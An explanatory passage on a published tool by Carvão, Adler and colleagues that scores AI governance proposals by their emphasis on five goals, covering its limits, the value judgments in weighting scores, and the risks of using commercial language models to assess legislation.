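A ministry may receive hundreds of proposals, far more than it can examine this closely. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for comparing them. The tool scores how much a document emphasizes each of five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. The team based the scoring guides on experts' advice and computer analysis of policy texts, and published the guides so that users can disagree with the choices.

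The tool could quickly show officials that a roadmap emphasizes industrial policy and barely mentions safety, as OpenAI's Australian blueprint did. It could also help them find proposals with different priorities to read alongside the roadmap. But a bill could mention safety often and still give the regulator no power to act. Carvão and colleagues designed the tool to measure emphasis, and they don't claim that it shows whether a policy would work or is desirable.

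Combining the scores into a ranking would require value judgments. Suppose one proposal scores 8 for safety and 3 for industrial policy, and another scores 5 and 7. If safety counts for 70 percent of the total, the first wins by 6.5 to 5.6. If the two goals count equally, the second wins by 6 to 5.5. Officials should choose the weights before they see the scores, for the same reason they should write down their aims before reading a roadmap.

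Automated comparison can also miss the importance of small differences in wording. In a 10,000-word bill, changing a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ could bring several more companies under the law but would barely change a score for emphasis. Software that lists every change between two drafts would catch it, but someone would still have to recognize that it mattered.

Many policymakers and analysts already ask commercial language models to interpret or score AI legislation. Carvão and colleagues warn that the answers vary with the model and the wording of the question, and that the values behind them are hard to see. A ministry that uses ChatGPT to assess OpenAI's roadmap also faces a conflict of interest. It can reduce the problem by running the same questions on a competitor's model and an open-weights one, then having staff read the passages where the models disagree and a random sample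 of the rest.
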